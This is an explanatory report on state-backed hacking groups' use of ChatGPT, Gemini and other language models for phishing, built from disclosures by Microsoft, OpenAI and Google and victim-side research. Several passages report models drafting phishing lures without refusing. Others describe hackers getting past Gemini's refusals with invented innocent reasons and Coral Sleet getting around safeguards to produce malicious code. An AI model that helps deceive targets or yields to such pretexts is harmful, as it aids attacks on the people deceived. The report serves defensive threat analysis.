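# State-backed hackers' use of language models for phishing: what Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have reported

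## The first disclosure: Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024

Since February 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have published reports on government-backed hackers who use their large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini that write text or code on request. Much of the reported use is for phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malware. In the early reports, the companies agreed that the models made these hackers faster but did not give them new abilities. The value of that judgement depends on how much the companies could see and how the hackers worked before they had the models.

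Spear-phishing is phishing tailored to a chosen person or organisation. The FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks, Academia* (2023), an advisory written with other US and South Korean agencies, describes how Kimsuky, a North Korean group, does this. The operators search public sources for people worth approaching, then pose as a real journalist or scholar. Their first message asks for an interview or an opinion and usually carries no link or attachment. They send the malicious document after the target replies. This approach is useful to spies because it gives them access to private mailboxes, and the replies themselves reveal what foreign policy experts think. A stolen mailbox also supplies genuine signatures and old emails for deceiving more important targets.

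A state-backed group is a hacking group that researchers judge to work for or with a government. Many reports call such a group an "advanced persistent threat", or APT. One group usually has several names because each security company names the activity it tracks. Microsoft uses weather terms, with Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. Other researchers call Microsoft's Forest Blizzard APT28 or Fancy Bear, and the NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025) lists all three as names for unit 26165 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* introduced a table of equivalent names, compiled with the security firm CrowdStrike, but each firm kept its own names.

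An LLM could help hackers choose targets, write the lure (the story or document that persuades someone to reply, click or open a file), translate it, and keep up the correspondence afterwards. An advisory from the FBI and its partners listed awkward English among the warning signs of a Kimsuky email, along with a Korean dialect used only in the North. A model can easily fix the awkward English. Kimsuky already had a program that generated emails from a sender, a recipient, a subject and a link, and the advisory reproduces its input form.

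### Tracing the accounts

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed that five state-backed groups had been using their models. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, gave most of the detail in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*. OpenAI published a shorter companion piece, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

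Microsoft's threat intelligence team was tracking more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them state-backed, and kept records of the online identities and servers they used. It collected signs of LLM use from infrastructure it had already tied to known groups and passed them to OpenAI, which looked for the corresponding activity on its own service and closed the accounts it identified. Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, said in SC Media's *Microsoft, OpenAI reveal ChatGPT use by state-sponsored hackers* that security teams study accounts, IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet) and other infrastructure, and that the attribution was based on the signals Microsoft normally uses.

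The companies therefore had grounds for suspicion before they read a conversation, which is how they could report requests that look entirely innocent. A question about radar imaging might come from any engineering student, but it is of interest when the account belongs to Russian military intelligence. Tom Burt, then Microsoft's vice president for customer security, used similar reasoning to defend a blanket ban on such groups. He told Reuters, in a story carried by the Deccan Herald, that Microsoft wanted to keep identified hackers away from the technology whether or not they had broken a law or the terms of service. The ban did not extend to Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

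The method has large blind spots. Microsoft could start only from groups it knew and infrastructure it recognised, so it could miss a new group, or a known one connecting through unfamiliar servers. The sample therefore probably leans towards operators who took little trouble to hide. Hackers who run an openly available model on their own computers leave no accounts, requests or answers for a company to inspect. CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models* argued at the time that groups willing to experiment on a closely watched service were likely trying open models too, and that the disclosure likely captured only a slice of the activity.

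An AI company also can't see what happens after a user copies the text, which is why both companies so often wrote "likely" in their accounts. They could see that someone had asked for a persuasive email, but neither reported whether the group sent it, who opened it, or whether it worked better than the group's earlier emails. They also gave outsiders no way to judge the scale. Burt and Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, both declined to tell Reuters how much activity they had found or how many accounts they had suspended. Microsoft described the five groups as a sample, and OpenAI conceded that it could not stop every instance of misuse.

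### The five groups

The table combines the two companies' accounts. The last column covers social engineering, which means deceiving people as opposed to breaking software.

| Group and other names | Country | Usual targets | Research, coding and other requests | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (APT28, Fancy Bear) | Russia | Defence, transport, government, energy, NGOs, IT | Satellite communication, radar imaging, basic scripts | None reported |
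| Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) | North Korea | Experts on North Korea | Finding experts and think tanks, known software flaws, basic scripts | Drafts likely meant for spear-phishing those experts |
| Crimson Sandstorm (Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten) | Iran | Defence, shipping, transport, health care, technology | App and web code, ways to evade detection | Phishing emails, two of which Microsoft described |
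| Charcoal Typhoon (Aquatic Panda) | China | Government, universities, communications, oil and gas, IT | Companies, security tools, software flaws, scripts, commands for use after a break-in | Translation and communication, likely for approaching targets |
| Salmon Typhoon (Maverick Panda, APT4) | China | US defence contractors, government agencies, cryptographic technology | Intelligence agencies, notable people, technical translation, coding errors | None reported |

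Emerald Sleet is Microsoft's name for the group the FBI calls Kimsuky, and its requests closely match the routine described in the 2023 advisory. In some, the group looked for think tanks, government organisations or experts concerned with defence or with North Korea's nuclear programme. In others, it generated text that Microsoft thought it would probably use to spear-phish people with regional expertise. During 2023 Microsoft had seen the group pose as universities and NGOs to get experts to reply with their views on policy. An email meant only to get a reply needs no malicious link, so a mail filter has little to detect and success depends almost entirely on the writing. Of the five groups, Emerald Sleet had the most obvious use for a fluent writing assistant.

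The Iranian case is the most concrete. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated one email made to look as if it came from an international development agency and another inviting prominent feminists to a website on feminism that the attackers had built. According to Microsoft, the group has often used similar "watering hole" attacks, in which hackers booby-trap a website that their targets are likely to visit. Bajak (2024), in the Associated Press story *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, added that AI helps to speed up and boost the production of such emails. That is plausible, but Microsoft's report gives no figures for speed or volume.

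There is less evidence that Charcoal Typhoon used language models for phishing. Microsoft mentions help with translation and communication, "likely to establish connections or manipulate targets", and OpenAI mentions content likely for use in phishing campaigns. Neither company describes a message or a recipient. The group concentrates on Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, so it would have an obvious use for translation.

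The companies did not link Forest Blizzard or Salmon Typhoon to phishing text. Forest Blizzard asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and wanted help with simple scripts for handling files and data. CyberScoop noted that the satellite questions could inform attacks on communications in Ukraine, while Microsoft thought the group was exploring the uses of a new technology. The group did use phishing, however. According to the NSA and its partners, spear-phishing was a regular part of unit 26165's campaign against Western logistics and technology companies, with emails typically written in the target's native language and sent to one person. The agencies do not explain how the unit wrote in those languages. It may have used other tools or its own linguists. Google also later found little Russian use of its models.

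Salmon Typhoon used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and other hacking groups. It also asked for code that may have had a malicious purpose, and the model declined. This is the only refusal that Microsoft describes. Others may have gone unreported, but the models apparently drafted phishing messages without refusing, probably because a request to interview a nuclear expert reads the same whether a scholar or a spy sends it.

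### The technique list and the companies' conclusion

Microsoft added an appendix of nine "LLM-themed" techniques. It wanted to place them in two catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation: ATT&CK, which gives defenders a common vocabulary for what attackers do, and ATLAS, its counterpart for threats to AI systems. With shared terms, one company can compare its cases with another's. The nine techniques are:

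- reconnaissance, or gathering intelligence with an LLM's help;
- social engineering, for which Microsoft's definition stresses translation and communication;
- writing or refining scripts;
- developing tools and programs, including malware;
- researching software vulnerabilities;
- crafting payloads, the working part of an attack;
- making malicious activity blend in with normal traffic;
- bypassing security features such as two-factor authentication;
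- developing resources, which includes modifying tools and planning operations.

Microsoft compiled the nine labels in its appendix from its findings and "other potential misuse of AI", so they are not an inventory of what the five groups did. Only five of them occur in the group profiles: reconnaissance, scripting, social engineering, vulnerability research and the evasion of anomaly detection. The profiles also use two labels that are missing from the appendix, one for technical translation and one for commands used inside a compromised system. The definitions are also loose. The appendix defines reconnaissance as collecting intelligence on technologies and vulnerabilities, yet Microsoft applies the same label to Emerald Sleet's search for people, which is the part that matters most for spear-phishing. Scripting is the most common label, applied to all five groups, while social engineering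 is applied to three.

The idea of a shared vocabulary caught on slowly. OpenAI sorted a later phishing and scripting case under similar headings. In March 2026, MITRE added an ATT&CK technique for gathering information on targets through AI services, including contact details for phishing (*Query Public AI Services*, 2026). It added more AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in the October 2026 version of ATT&CK (*Updates*, 2026).

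Microsoft concluded that the groups were using AI as "another productivity tool on the offensive landscape". Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet observed "particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques", and they had identified no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. Burt told Reuters that the hackers were using the technology "like any other user".

OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what people could already do with publicly available tools that did not use AI. It based this on earlier red-team assessments, in which outside experts probe a system for ways to misuse it, and found the five groups' behaviour consistent with those results. That finding is weaker than it may sound, because nobody had measured how much faster or better any of the groups worked with the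 model than without it.

Phishing could have improved without any new technique, since emails without spelling mistakes may catch more people. Microsoft's own publications from that day are mixed on whether it had. In *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, Arsenault introduced a companion report in which Microsoft described an "influx of perfectly written emails", free of the mistakes that often give phishing away. Microsoft attributed the change to attackers' use of AI, but it did not explain how it knew that a model had written the emails, and it did not link them to the five groups.

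Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran whom Bajak quoted, asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Edward Amoroso, a former chief security officer of AT&T, acknowledged that the threat might not be immediately obvious but expected language models to become one of the most powerful weapons states have.

### Microsoft's return to the subject in March 2026

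Two years later, in *AI as tradecraft*, Microsoft largely stopped describing hackers as exploring AI and described them using it throughout an operation, from researching targets and drafting lures to debugging malware and summarising stolen files. It called AI a "force multiplier" that reduces technical friction. Most malicious use still consisted of producing text, code or media, and human operators kept control over objectives, targeting and the decision to deploy. Microsoft's assessment of human control had changed less than the list of uses might suggest. One of the examples, Emerald Sleet's research into a known Microsoft software flaw, had already appeared in the 2024 report.

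Much of the new material concerns North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Microsoft tracks part of this activity as Jasper Sleet. The group's operators used AI to study job adverts, build suitable personas and, once hired, answer colleagues' emails in a consistent tone. This correspondence lasts as long as the job does, and almost every request for AI help with it would look normal coming from an honest employee.

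Coral Sleet, another North Korean group, went furthest in automating its lures. Microsoft reported that the group used agentic tools (AI systems that carry out a series of steps instead of answering one request at a time) in a "fully AI-enabled workflow" for developing lures from end to end. This included creating websites for fake companies, setting up remote servers, and rapidly testing and deploying payloads. Coral Sleet often approaches people with job interviews or financial opportunities, so its lures include company websites for targets who look up the supposed employer. The group also got around a model's safeguards to generate malicious code.

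It is unclear how a fully AI-enabled workflow fits with Microsoft's general statement that humans stay in charge. Most likely, people still chose whom to deceive and when to attack, while the tools produced the materials for the deception, but Microsoft does not describe how closely anyone supervised the tools. It treated the case as an early sign and, as of March 2026, had not seen hackers use agents on a large scale. It attributed this to poor reliability and operational risk, but expected that agents might eventually refine phishing campaigns continuously with little human direction.

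In 2024 the companies had relied on evidence from accounts and requests. In 2026 Microsoft also examined code from OtterCookie, a piece of malware that Coral Sleet uses, and found green tick emojis marking successful steps and conversational comments explaining the program's logic. It considered these consistent with AI assistance. They suggest AI use but don't prove it, since human programmers write odd comments too, and a competently written email seldom contains even that much evidence. Microsoft asserted that fluent, error-free lures raise click-through rates, but gave no figure. Less than three years earlier, the FBI had listed bad grammar as a warning sign. Microsoft now advised defenders to look at how a sender behaves, what infrastructure delivers the message and whether the context makes sense, and not to depend on the language alone.

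## OpenAI's later cases: SweetSpecter and UTA0388

In their first disclosure, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI connected an email drafted with a model to one that a target received. Two later OpenAI cases, both involving groups linked to China, provide some of the missing evidence. OpenAI supplied provider evidence, which consists of the accounts, requests and model answers that an AI company sees on its own service. Security firms and researchers supplied victim-side evidence, which consists of the emails, malware and compromised machines at the receiving end. The second case, UTA0388, is more informative because the same email address appeared in both kinds of evidence.

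### SweetSpecter

SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group that emerged in 2023, pursued political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia before it targeted OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), a "credible source" warned the company in May 2024 that the group was sending malware to the work and personal email addresses of some OpenAI employees. OpenAI did not name the source, though it credited its picture of the email to Proofpoint, an email security firm.

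The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support. Opening their attachment, "some problems.zip", would have displayed a document full of ChatGPT error messages while a program called SugarGh0st RAT started in the background. The program would have let the group run commands, take screenshots and copy files. The lure was sensible because OpenAI presumably gets many real complaints about error messages.

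OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that the company's existing controls had blocked the emails before they reached work inboxes. Unlike Kimsuky's opening messages, these emails carried an attachment that a filter could detect. OpenAI described the attempts as failed, but it didn't separately report what happened to the emails sent to personal mailboxes, which a company's filters don't normally protect.

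After receiving the tip, OpenAI studied the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used it, much as it had followed Microsoft's leads a few months earlier. The link to SweetSpecter depends on the source's assessment, and OpenAI wrote only that the accounts "likely" belonged to the group.

OpenAI published twelve examples of the account holders' requests, sorted by Microsoft's list of techniques. Most were technical, including questions about known software flaws, website-management systems popular abroad, and ways into the infrastructure of a prominent car manufacturer. Two concerned deception. In one, the group asked which themes would interest government employees and what to name an attachment so that filters would let it through. In the other, it supplied a job recruitment message and asked for variations.

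Neither request matches the emails to OpenAI's staff, which came from a supposed customer and were about technical faults. OpenAI did not report that its models had written those emails or the malware in them, so the evidence doesn't show that the hackers used ChatGPT to attack OpenAI. The requests fit better with SweetSpecter's phishing of governments at the same time, although OpenAI did not tie them to any particular message.

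OpenAI concluded, as it had in February 2024, that its models gave the group no abilities or ideas beyond what it could have found in public sources. This is hard to dispute for the recruitment message, since the group already had one and wanted variations of it. Nobody reported whether the variations fooled more people than the original.

### UTA0388 as its targets saw it

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* described this group in July 2025, before anyone had publicly linked it to AI, and called it UNK_DropPitch. In April and May, the group had emailed analysts of Taiwan's semiconductor industry at large investment firms, claiming to represent a fictitious investment company and proposing to work together. A link in one of the emails led to HealthKick, a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder hidden access to a machine). By June the group was also targeting American universities and think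 tanks.

Another security firm, Volexity, tracked the group as UTA0388 and saw far more of its correspondence. OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025) summarizes Volexity's findings and mentions dozens of spear-phishing campaigns over three months, in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The group posed as senior researchers at made-up institutions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, the group sent as many as 26 phishing emails within three days.

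The emails contained mistakes that a person checking them before sending would probably have caught. Some mixed English, Mandarin and German in one message, and the email company Paubox also mentions unrealistic email addresses. Several of the archives that carried the malware contained pornographic videos, nonsensical text or Buddhist chants, for no apparent reason. Other errors were harder for a recipient to notice. An invented foreign institute can go undetected because, as the Swedish security firm Truesec pointed out, many people can recognise a fake address in their own country but would struggle with one in a country they don't know.

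The group's first emails usually contained the malicious link. In later waves, The Hacker News (2025) reported, it sent the link only after winning some trust, a method known as rapport-building phishing that Kimsuky had used for years. The exchange is probably the hardest part for hackers writing in a foreign language, because each reply from the target needs a new and suitable answer. A language model could help a great deal with writing those answers.

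### UTA0388 as OpenAI saw it

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Cyber Operation* (2025) that it had closed a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of UNK_DropPitch and UTA0388. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The operators used Chinese and were interested in Taiwan's chip industry, American academics and think tanks, and organisations of ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI considered this consistent with the needs of Chinese intelligence but did not name an agency.

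The operators typically had ChatGPT write a short, formally polite phishing email from an invented academic, industry figure or conference representative. They then asked for small changes, such as a different tone, regional vocabulary or a reference to a specific institution. They worked in English, Japanese and Chinese, using both the simplified characters of the mainland and the traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Taiwanese analyst would have good reason to distrust a supposed local colleague who wrote in simplified characters.

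Despite this attention to detail, the operators left implausible sample contact details in the signatures. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated programmers, and noted that they discussed the finer points of encryption but used a simple fixed key.

OpenAI found that the operators mainly wanted "incremental efficiency in existing workflows", and that its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities". It attributed the advantage to fluent language, adaptation to local habits and persistence, which likely meant fewer language errors and quicker corrections when something failed. These gains still matter for a group that approaches people in several languages while posing as their professional peers, because fluent and locally appropriate writing is a large part of its work.

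### Putting the evidence together

Volexity could only infer from the emails that the group used AI. It acknowledged that no single oddity proved the use of a language model, but thought that together they strongly supported it. It had "medium confidence" that the group used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to generate and send messages, in some cases with little or no human oversight. The "or otherwise" is sensible, because a badly configured mailing program could also put German text in a Chinese email. OpenAI's account records showed that operators tied to the group had asked a model for phishing text, which removed much of the doubt.

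OpenAI had drafts without recipients, while Volexity and Proofpoint supplied the delivered emails and the malware and identified the targets. Besides the shared address, a second link was that some of the code the operators worked on with ChatGPT resembled the group's own malware. Volexity calls this malware GOVERSHELL and found five versions of it between April and September 2025.

OpenAI and Volexity did not reach their findings entirely independently. OpenAI's report, which came out slightly earlier in the same week, cited Volexity's work, so the two companies had presumably been in contact. Neither company has publicly matched a specific ChatGPT draft to a delivered email, so it is unclear how many of the messages Volexity collected came from ChatGPT. OpenAI's list of languages does not include French or German. The list may be incomplete, or the group may have written its French and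 German emails with another tool.

OpenAI's and Volexity's accounts also differ somewhat on how closely people supervised the work. OpenAI described operators taking care over regional vocabulary, while Volexity described messages that apparently nobody had read. Both accounts could be accurate if people prepared the basic text and software then assembled and sent the individual emails. Proofpoint concluded that someone was probably entering commands by hand after a break-in, because the commands that reached the targets' machines contained typing errors.

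Further evidence from the victims' side came in April 2026 from Brown, Scott and colleagues (2026), who work with the Citizen Lab, a research unit at the University of Toronto. *Tall Tales* describes digital attacks against Chinese diaspora groups and journalists. It shows that an email address Volexity had recorded was also used to write to the World Uyghur Congress and to a Tibetan activist. The two emails were nearly identical, apart from details such as the sender's supposed location and employer. The activist's copy contained three different personal names, which the researchers considered a possible AI hallucination (something a model made up).

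However, mismatched names alone are weak evidence. Brown and colleagues also followed SEQUIN CARP, another China-linked group, whose emails to journalists had the same flaw. They attributed its mistakes to people losing track of their false identities, because the wrong names seemed to belong to other characters the group was playing or people it was impersonating. The names in the other emails, by contrast, looked random.

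The Citizen Lab's report is also inconsistent about who sent them. In one passage the researchers equate Volexity's group with GLITTER CARP, their name for a group that steals passwords through fake login pages. Elsewhere they treat the senders of HealthKick as a separate group that approached some of the same organisations at the same time. The second reading fits better with Proofpoint's tracking of the password thieves and UNK_DropPitch under different names.

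None of this shows whether AI made the campaigns more successful. Volexity said it did not have enough data to judge, though it expected the volume of tailored emails, even those in the wrong language, to create many chances to break in. The economics of Chinese state hacking may help explain why a group would tolerate so many errors. Brown and colleagues describe a market in which private contractors sell the state large numbers of cheap operations. Leaked documents from one contractor, I-Soon, list a price of about $55,000 for collecting data from Vietnam's economy ministry. A group working on such terms can tolerate many botched emails if a few succeed, though it is not known whether UTA0388 is a contractor.

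### DeepSeek and the use of several models

The operators also used ChatGPT to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. OpenAI thought they appeared to be exploring automated mass phishing, in which software would analyse web pages, compile a list of people to email, and generate content likely to interest each of them. The operators would then have much less to do between researching targets and writing lures.

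OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead or, if it did, which model it used. The signs of unsupervised sending that Volexity found are roughly what such a system would produce, but a much simpler program could also have produced them. If the group polished sample emails with ChatGPT and generated most of its emails elsewhere, OpenAI would have seen the slow, careful work but missed the stage where automation might have made the most difference. Its statement about "our model" could then be correct and still leave out most of what AI did for the group. If the group used a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model, it is possible that no company has a record of that work.

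OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the full October report that included the UTA0388 case, describes the use of multiple models as a growing trend. It gives another example from influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had exposed an operation by people whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had closed the year before. OpenAI recognised them only because Anthropic published enough detail.

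A later case suggests that one company's refusal may achieve little. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. According to those reports, the wider effort involved locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. This case involved propaganda and harassment rather than phishing, but a hacking group could switch models just as easily.

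Operators from China sometimes choose American models even when they could use Chinese ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that two networks likely based in China used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. OpenAI called this ironic and said it could not tell why they had picked an American product.

### OpenAI's assessments in 2025 and 2026

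Before the UTA0388 case, OpenAI had found several state-linked groups using its models for various ordinary tasks. In June 2025, it tied accounts to the Chinese groups APT5 and APT15, which used them for translation, scripting and research into software flaws (OpenAI, *Vixen and Keyhole Panda*, 2025). In another case that month, which was closer to phishing, Chinese-speaking users had ChatGPT translate messages into English that resembled social engineering attempts (OpenAI, 2025). The messages supposedly came from employees of three organisations interested in geopolitics, including "Focus Lens News" and "Visionary Advisory Group".

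In October 2025 OpenAI summarized what it had seen in the more than 40 networks it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. It said hackers, scammers and propagandists were repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new methods around it. In the hacking cases, OpenAI said its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests, so most of the activity it saw involved requests that looked innocent by themselves.

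One of those cases involved Korean-speaking operators whose activity overlapped with a campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea that the security firm Trellix had described. The activity was consistent with what researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI could not independently attribute it to them. The operators drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency, made to look like messages from government bodies or financial companies. They evidently did not need translation, but they may have wanted text that sounded South Korean, given that the FBI had listed North Korean dialect among the signs of a Kimsuky email, although OpenAI did not report requests of that kind.

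OpenAI's February 2026 report described a case it named "Silver Lining Playbook". A small set of accounts, likely from China, used the model to draft English emails to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The supposed sender, a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting, offered well-paid consulting work. The emails flattered recipients about their government experience, stayed vague about what the work involved, and tried to move the conversation quickly to a video call. One user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai so that the model could personalise an email to that person. The user of one account also asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video.

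These emails were not phishing in the strict sense, because OpenAI did not describe any attempt to steal a password or deliver malware. OpenAI compared them to a foreign intelligence service's approach to a potential recruit. There was fairly good evidence that the users were not who they claimed to be. They wrote their requests in simplified characters, which people in Hong Kong do not usually use, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. But OpenAI did not say that the Chinese state was behind them, and it could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails or received a reply. It reported no link between the accounts and delivered messages, such as the shared email address in the UTA0388 case.

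OpenAI's reporting then shifted towards other kinds of misuse. Its June 2026 report dealt only with influence operations. In August, OpenAI described scams run from Cambodia (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*) and a Russian campaign to promote a supposed expert institute (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Its 8 October report covered Russian and Iranian propaganda. Antoniuk (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian part included a cluster of fake journalists, a disguise that phishing groups also favour.

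These subjects do not establish that state-backed phishers had given up ChatGPT. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and the hackers may have become harder to identify or moved to models that OpenAI cannot observe. OpenAI's judgement that UTA0388 had gained no new capabilities applies only to that group's use of the models available in 2025, and the more capable models of 2026 would need a separate assessment.

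## Google's reports on Gemini, 2025 to 2026

Google began with a survey, whereas OpenAI mostly reported its hacking cases one group at a time. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers the government-backed groups that Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had found using the web version of Gemini.

Google's team started with groups it already tracked by technical signals, such as the servers they use, and matched those signals to activity on Google's own services. Analysts then examined what the groups had asked Gemini, partly with the help of a language model, and looked for any new kind of attack. Like Microsoft's method in 2024, this one misses groups that the company doesn't recognise. But Google also detects and disrupts phishing campaigns against its users, so it can sometimes see both what a group asked a model and whom it tried to deceive. OpenAI had needed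 other companies' help to learn whom the groups targeted.

Google found groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, including over 20 Chinese groups, more than 10 Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian. It described only these four countries' groups in any detail. The Iranian groups used Gemini the most, although there were fewer of them than Chinese groups. Google gave shares of use but no totals, so readers cannot tell whether the heaviest users sent hundreds of requests or hundreds of thousands.

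### APT42

APT42 accounted for more than 30% of the Iranian groups' use of Gemini. It was experienced at phishing long before Google reported this. Google's *Iranian backed group steps up phishing campaigns against Israel, U.S* (2024) associates it with Iran's Revolutionary Guard and lists its usual targets in Israel and the United States: current and former officials, political campaigns, diplomats, and people at think tanks, NGOs and universities who contribute to foreign policy debates. According to The Record, it has also imitated media brands and sent phishing emails to Israeli journalists and computer science professors.

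APT42 used Gemini to research organisations of interest and individual policy and defence experts. The group also used it to write and edit material for phishing campaigns, including texts on cybersecurity, and tailored some of the output to a US defence organisation. It asked for translations into fluent English and text adapted to a local culture. Google did not report which of these texts the group sent.

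Google reported that most of APT42's effort with Gemini went into publicly known software vulnerabilities, although it also wrote that the group's requests reflected its focus on successful phishing. The group asked, for instance, for a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023 and for information on flaws in particular products. Google did not explain how it measured effort.

Some of APT42's requests may not have been for phishing. The group asked for explanations of American aerospace systems and researched China's defence industry. That knowledge would help someone write a believable email to a defence expert, but a military intelligence service would want it anyway. APT42 also asked for help with training material on how attackers can use AI, which Google took as a sign that the group was studying AI tools for its own operations.

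### North Korean and Russian groups

North Korean groups asked Gemini about the American and South Korean militaries, defence contractors, and companies in 13 countries. Some questions concerned organisations the same group had tried to attack in phishing and malware campaigns that Google had already detected. The 2024 disclosures did not link research to phishing in this way. The link is weak, though, because Google did not report whether the questions came before or after the emails, and North Korean hackers have reasons to be interested in defence contractors at any time.

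Google also found that APT43, its name for the group the FBI calls Kimsuky, had visited several public chatbots and image generators other than Gemini, including some that produce realistic portraits. Google could not tell why the group visited the chatbots. Based on the group's history, it thought the chatbots might help with lures and rapport-building emails.

Russian groups made limited use of Gemini, most of it apparently harmless. Google did not know why they used it so little, but suggested several explanations. The groups may have avoided Western platforms for fear of being monitored. They may have used Russian AI products or run models on their own machines, which would give them full control. Or they may have preferred another Western company's model.

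Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) partly supports the idea that they were using something else. It describes malware that APT28, the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, used against Ukraine. While running on a victim's computer, the malware queried Qwen, a Chinese model, for commands to gather system information and copy documents. It sent these queries through Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, probably using stolen access keys. The group was therefore willing to use a Western service, at least under someone else's name.

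### Faster and at higher volume

Google concluded in January 2025 that generative AI allows hackers "to move faster and at higher volume". It saw no indication that they were developing novel capabilities. Microsoft and OpenAI had concluded much the same a year earlier. Google also thought the models of the time were unlikely to provide breakthroughs on their own. For skilled hackers, it compared the models to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits made for security testers that hackers also use to avoid building everything themselves. Less skilled hackers could use the models to learn and to produce tools more quickly.

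The comparison is consistent with a large effect, since both toolkits became common in real attacks even though they did little that an expert could not do by hand. It fits phishing less well than coding, because security firms have learned to recognise the traces that standard toolkits leave, while a model can word every email differently.

Google added that it had not seen hackers get better at bypassing its own defences. This is closer to evidence about results than anything in the 2024 disclosures, because Google can observe attacks on its users. But it covers only Google's defences, and a first email without a link may not need to bypass them.

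### How the wording changed

Google continued its reporting in the GTIG AI Threat Tracker series, which began in November 2025. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared in February, followed by editions in May, September and November. The descriptions became steadily more dramatic, mostly for reasons unrelated to phishing.

| Report | How Google described the situation | What the description mainly concerned |
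|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI lets hackers work "faster and at higher volume" | All uses, including phishing |
| November 2025 | Hackers no longer use AI "just for productivity gains" | Malware that consults a model while running |
| February 2026 | Models are "essential tools" for government-backed groups | Technical research, choosing targets, writing lures |
| May 2026 | "Industrial-scale application of generative models" | Software flaws, malware, bulk access to models |
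| September 2026 | "From Prompting to Autonomy" (subtitle) | Automated attacks, theft of AI software and accounts |
| November 2026 | "Crosses a Significant Threshold" (subtitle) | Break-ins that run without a person |

Google had also begun to draw on more sources. The January survey covered requests typed into Gemini, while the November 2025 edition draws on what Google called the broader threat landscape. By May 2026, the evidence included investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The January survey would probably have missed malware that queries a Chinese model through another company's platform, so some of the apparent change comes from Google looking in more places.

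Google based its November 2025 announcement on five pieces of malware, two of which it labelled experimental. It linked only APT28's program to a state. Sandra Joyce, vice-president for Google Threat Intelligence, was slightly more cautious than the report's summary, writing that hackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware in active operations.

The same edition describes two state-backed phishing cases, neither of which fits the announcement. APT42 used Gemini to write lures about security technology, geopolitics or event invitations, often posing as someone from a prominent think tank. It also used Gemini to translate articles and messages with specialised vocabulary. UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, used Gemini to write lures about cryptocurrency. (Google uses "UNC", short for "uncategorised", for activity it has not matched to an established group.)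 UNC1069 also had Gemini write excuses in Spanish and requests to reschedule meetings, which someone deceiving a Spanish speaker over several weeks would need.

After each case, Google wrote that the activity resembled its January findings, which had shown hackers using Gemini for productivity rather than novel capabilities, so its assessment of phishing had not changed. Some hackers got past Gemini's refusals by inventing an innocent reason for a request, and Google said it had used these cases to strengthen the model.

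APT42 also tried to build a "Data Processing Agent" that would turn questions in ordinary language into searches of sensitive personal data. The group wanted to find the owner of a phone number, follow a person's travel patterns, and list people with shared characteristics. Such a tool could help it choose phishing targets, but could equally be used to track dissidents. Google disabled the accounts but did not report where the data came from or whether the tool worked.

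### From research to phishing

The February 2026 edition has the most information on phishing. Google wrote that it now better understood how requests to Gemini led to real operations, because it had seen "direct and indirect links" between the two. These links are stronger in some cases than in others.

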